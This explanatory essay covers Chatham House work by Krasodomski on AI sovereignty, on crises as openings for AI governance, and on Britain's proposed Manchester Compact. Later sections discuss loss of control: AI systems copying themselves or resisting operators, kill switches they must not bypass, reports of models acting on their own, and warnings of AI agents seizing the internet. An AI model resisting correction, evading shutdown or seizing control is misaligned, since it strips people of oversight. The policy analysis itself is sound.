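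One reason for wanting more control is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when it is stored abroad. Chatham House found that this was a growing worry among allies. But the authors think no country can be fully self-sufficient in AI, not even the US or China, because the supply chains are too interconnected. The EU planned to spend €20 billion on computing centres for AI, about 5 percent of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a single American data centre project.

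They therefore offer four partial routes:

| Route | What the country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of the chip machinery maker ASML | Large investment in a niche that may not last |
| Align | Commits to US or Chinese technology in return for access | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate | Little room to act if the superpower's priorities change |
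| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other countries | The EU | Slow coordination, and continued dependence on US cloud companies |
| Hedge | Combines foreign suppliers with some technology of its own | Japan | Complex systems to run, and suspicion from rival powers |

ASML is the most impressive example of specialising, but probably the least useful one. It is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but it took decades to reach that position and didn't get there through a national AI strategy. The paper admits that nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. It also warns that a country can lose what it has built, as Britain did when Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, and recommends giving governments the power to block such sales.

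The UAE is also unusual because it had capital and cheap energy to offer, so it could bargain for access to advanced models and a large data centre. A country with less to offer would get worse terms. Chatham House recommends putting the terms in writing and keeping enough technical staff at home to be able to leave the deal, but a poor country may struggle to do either.

Sharing may suit small groups of similar countries better than the whole EU. The authors suggest that Nordic states could build data centres together and take advantage of the cold. Hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to make American, European and Chinese products work together. Open models make this easier because a country can adapt several to its own language. Relying on foreign open models is still dependence, but the authors much prefer it to relying on closed ones.

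The four routes are a useful way to compare strategies, but the paper does not test whether countries that follow them end up with more control. Countries can also combine routes. France, for example, supports its own AI company, Mistral, and takes part in EU projects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) later reached a similar view, that middle powers cannot match the superpowers and would be unwise to cut themselves off from them.

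Public AI has a much smaller place in this paper than in the 2024 collection. It appears mainly as one of several ways to avoid dependence on a single company, and the paper's stated aim is a "pragmatic assessment". Krasodomski may have become less hopeful about public alternatives, but this is weak evidence because he is the last of four named authors and the paper had a different purpose from a collection of proposals.

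### The AI boom

How much a country should spend on any of this depends on how good AI is and how fast it is improving. When Krasodomski chaired the discussion on the state of AI in October 2025, he told the audience that countries were betting on AI to transform their economies and public services, and that it was "tricky to assess" those bets without knowing where the technology stood.

Krasodomski described three possible futures. In one, AI soon becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, as the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in a new book. In another, current methods reach their limits, as the psychologist Gary Marcus expected. Krasodomski added a third, in which the science changes little while companies keep spending more on computing, energy and training. He asked what that would produce by 2030.

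He then pressed his guests on reliability. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere said that the best models of the day succeeded about 70 percent of the time on a standard test of customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. Krasodomski replied that he would not accept even a 95 percent chance of being flown to the right place. In the Chatham House transcript, he then asks why industry and the British government were nevertheless so bullish about using AI in public services.

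Simon Biggs of Anthropic answered that a person or a simple piece of software can often catch the remaining errors. Krasodomski agreed and said the effects on the economy would be "enormous" if AI could do 70 or 80 percent of every task. He was chairing, so he may have been drawing out his guests more than giving his own opinion. But he was clearly sceptical of the sales pitch and unwilling to dismiss the technology over its mistakes.

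Biggs also named chips, talent and energy as the main bottlenecks for any country. Krasodomski and his colleagues listed all three among the limits on middle powers in the paper they published four months later.

He returned to the subject on 7 August 2026 in an episode of Chatham House's podcast *Independent Thinking*. Maddox hosted, and the other guests were James Kynge, who studies China, and Creon Butler, who runs the institute's work on the global economy. According to Chatham House's *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026), they discussed whether an AI crash could drag down economies that had invested too much, after $2.6 trillion of spending on AI, data centres and advanced chipmaking. They also compared America's reliance on private companies with China's efforts to spread cheap AI through poorer countries. The summary does not attribute views on either question to Krasodomski or the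 other guests.

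## What does he argue about AI risk and international control?

Krasodomski wants countries to agree on controls for powerful AI. In March 2026 he and three colleagues argued that countries probably would not do so until something had gone badly wrong. By December he was calling on Britain to seek an agreement immediately. One danger he has in mind is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

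### Why it might take a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by Rowan Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, makes the pessimistic case. The Ford Foundation supported the paper, which draws on interviews with crisis experts in 2025.

The argument begins with the US and China, the two leading AI powers. The US can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to let a treaty do it. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders how it trains its models or give them the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without inspections, neither country could be sure that the other was keeping its word. Most other countries fear losing access to the technology, so they are reluctant to push for strict rules.

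The paper argues that international bodies are too weak to break the deadlock. It says the UN, the OECD, the EU and the G20 (a group of large economies that includes the US and China) are among those that have not "delivered substantial progress". Governments also lack money and information. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which the paper says is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and governments do not agree on whose evidence to trust.

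A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. After a sudden, very visible disaster, leaders can use emergency powers, opponents find it harder to block new rules, and rival governments may want the same solution. The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and the old interests regain influence.

The paper argues that what comes of an AI crisis depends largely on preparation. Governments in a hurry use the plans and institutions they already have, so the countries that have prepared will write rules that the others have to follow. The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and giving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, a formal role in emergencies. It also recommends hotlines between governments, like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War, and emergency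 powers that have preset triggers and remain subject to the courts.

### What happened after three earlier crises

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the paper's best example. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values and hit all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to act, and their central banks and finance ministries had the powers to do so. Afterwards the G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the financial system, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

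The second case is WannaCry, ransomware that locked people's files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response to WannaCry, and its technical expertise gave it the credibility to do so. The government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Much less changed internationally, because no institution was responsible for handling such attacks. According to the paper, WannaCry helped clarify which targets are off-limits to states in cyberspace. But a footnote dates the UN's norms on this to as early as 2015, so the attack may have strengthened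 them but did not create them.

Krasodomski and his co-authors treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning, calling it the "failure mode" that AI governance has to avoid. The pandemic's official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million. Yet governments mostly acted separately, argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Even the Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted has no binding commitments on fair access to vaccines.

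### The five conditions

The paper ends with five conditions that governments and companies should work towards before a crisis. One of its scenarios is a simultaneous failure of the main AI providers, which could bring down banking, healthcare and food distribution around the world. The paper does not test that scenario against the conditions, so the table below is only an illustration.

| Condition | What it would mean in this case | Main difficulty |
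|---|---|---|
| Governments treat the incident as a shared threat | They publicly agree on what caused the failure | If it looks like an attack, they may blame each other |
| A trusted authority can act | AI safety institutes lead the technical response | They would need legal powers and the companies' internal records |
| The technical tools exist | Engineers can find the fault, fix it and move vital services to backups | Emergency shutdown switches are no help when the systems are already down |
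| Institutions are ready | The Financial Stability Board coordinates help for banks | Hospitals and food distributors have no obvious equivalent for AI failures |
| The main players have reason to cooperate | Every major power loses enough to want common rules | China has its own AI companies, which might gain from an American outage |

The last difficulty looks the most serious. If only American providers failed, the US and its allies would bear most of the damage, and China might see little reason to accept new limits. The result would probably resemble what followed WannaCry, with domestic reforms and perhaps an agreement among allies. A fault in software used by both American and Chinese companies would give the two governments a better reason to work together.

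### Does the argument hold up?

Three cases can illustrate this argument but not establish it. The authors chose them for their variety and say they have not surveyed crises fully. They attribute the success of 2008 to four things: harm that fell on all the major powers, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. With only one clear international success, the cases cannot show which of the four mattered most. Something else may have mattered more, such as the US and China not competing for supremacy in banking as they now are in AI.

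Another of the paper's examples is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. Countries agreed on safety conventions afterwards despite the Cold War, although the Soviet Union suffered much of the harm. Evenly shared harm may therefore be less important than the paper suggests. How relevant Chernobyl is to AI is also debatable. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a 2023 comment, argued that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate over regulation.

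The authors also cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had led the drafting years earlier, so the text was ready when governments wanted it. This is good evidence for writing treaties in advance. But no sudden disaster led to the amendment, so it is also weak evidence that countries can sometimes reach agreement without one.

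Krasodomski and his co-authors argue that a crisis can bring countries together under the right conditions. They do not claim that any big enough crisis will do so, an idea that COVID-19 refutes. But they drew the conditions from the same three cases they use to support the argument, so the cases naturally fit. A fairer test would be to apply the conditions to crises they had not already studied.

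COVID-19 remains a problem for the paper's argument. The paper blames the poor response to the pandemic on weak institutions, distrust of experts and national rivalry, and it describes the politics of AI in almost the same terms. The pandemic made much of this worse. Without better preparation, the response to an AI crisis seems more likely to resemble that of 2020 than the response to the 2008 financial crisis. The paper acknowledges this possibility and notes that climate change has not produced adequate commitments either.

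For a draft treaty to be useful, the paper says, countries must first agree on its main obligations and, in general terms, how to enforce them. These are among the things they cannot agree on now. The paper argues that governments can talk more freely when they do not yet have to sign or pay for anything, and can leave the hardest questions for later. That might work for a duty to report accidents, but it is harder to see it working for inspections of Chinese and American laboratories.

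### Would there be time to respond?

The paper treats loss of control as one possible crisis among several, alongside financial collapse and the misuse of autonomous weapons, but loss of control could leave governments much less time to respond. In 2008 they could rescue banks within days and write better rules later. America's main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, did not pass until July 2010. If an AI system were copying itself or resisting its operators, governments might not have even two weeks.

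Krasodomski and his co-authors propose building ways to stop an AI system into the system itself. A "circuit breaker" would interrupt a model when it began to produce something dangerous, such as the missing step in a plan for a chemical attack. A "kill switch" would shut the system down or pause it. Both could give governments time to respond, but only if developers had installed them and the AI could not bypass them. A company's kill switch would also not stop copies running on other people's computers.

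More fundamentally, the approach assumes people will still be in charge after the crisis, so it suits an accident they can contain. If the first serious loss of control were irreversible, rules written afterwards would be useless. Smaller incidents could serve as warnings, but governments may ignore them. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said in July 2026 that their models had acted on their own. Britain was still calling for an international agreement at the end of November.

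Some researchers therefore want governments to act before any disaster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then pushing hard for an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would not be enough for the US to slow down on its own. Lifland was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, not to the Chatham House paper, but the two positions differ mainly on what is politically possible. Lifland would need to explain why Washington and Beijing would agree now, and Krasodomski and his colleagues why waiting is safe.

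Krasodomski and his co-authors call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement made in advance. They do not recommend waiting for a crisis, which they consider undesirable, and they write that preparation guarantees nothing. They decline to say what good AI governance would look like, since its supporters want different things. Much of their advice, such as getting companies to share more safety information with governments, would be useful even if no crisis came.

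### Anthropic's warning

Krasodomski returned to the risk of losing control of AI in his September 2026 Chatham House comment, *Is AI really getting out of control?* According to its summary, people should take "Anthropic's warning" seriously but should not let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

Krasodomski was probably referring to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on Saturday 12 September. The picture file that accompanies Krasodomski's comment is dated the following Monday. Amodei wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, as Veiga reported.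 He also called for cooperation between companies and between countries, with more outside observers, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

"Anthropic's warning" could also refer to statements by Anthropic researchers. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company and written that people building AI sincerely believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes a third researcher, Samuel Marks. But the chief executive's essay fits the phrase better, because the researchers were giving their own views.

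Other commentators were more dismissive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Krasodomski's position is closer to that of Karpf (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but did not think the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

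That is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's proposals, but it does not make the warning false, because a company can benefit from safety rules that are also necessary. The risk of entrenchment depends on how the rules are designed. A rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect them from competitors, while one that applied only to the most powerful models would not affect most smaller companies.

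Krasodomski's concern about China also applies to part of Amodei's argument. Amodei wrote that if companies like his did not build AI, it might end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Governments could use that as a reason to stay ahead of China whatever the consequences, even though Amodei was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Anyone who accepts the danger but rejects a race with China needs some kind of agreement with Beijing, which was Krasodomski's next subject.

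### Britain, the G20 and the Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was planning to use the presidency to secure a global AI agreement, with Britain acting as an honest broker.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this a tipping point and proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep people in control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

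- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims for a negotiation, and the announcement does not explain how countries would enforce them. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business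 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

Krasodomski responded within days with *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Its summary says that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the US and China on board.

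The US will be hard to persuade. The Deccan Herald reported that the Trump administration had already rejected "centralised control" of AI by international bodies when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg. The G20 did agree on *The AI Prosperity Compact* in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, but it opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. China would probably object most to the third guardrail, if independent checks meant letting outsiders examine its models.

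The December proposal seems inconsistent with the March paper, which named the G20 among the bodies that had failed to make real progress. The paper also said better summits and clearer principles would not overcome the conflict of interests, yet the Manchester Compact so far consists of a planned summit agreement and four principles. Krasodomski may have become more hopeful after the autumn's warnings, or he may simply have thought Britain should use the opportunity it had.

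The two positions are easier to reconcile if the compact is partly a way to prepare for an accident. The March paper recommended drafting agreements early and praised the G20's role after the financial crisis. Even if Washington and Beijing refused to sign in 2027, negotiators could leave behind a text and technical standards for governments to use after an accident. But the summary of his December comment is about preventing a loss of control, and a treaty that came into force only after a loss of control would be too late to prevent it.
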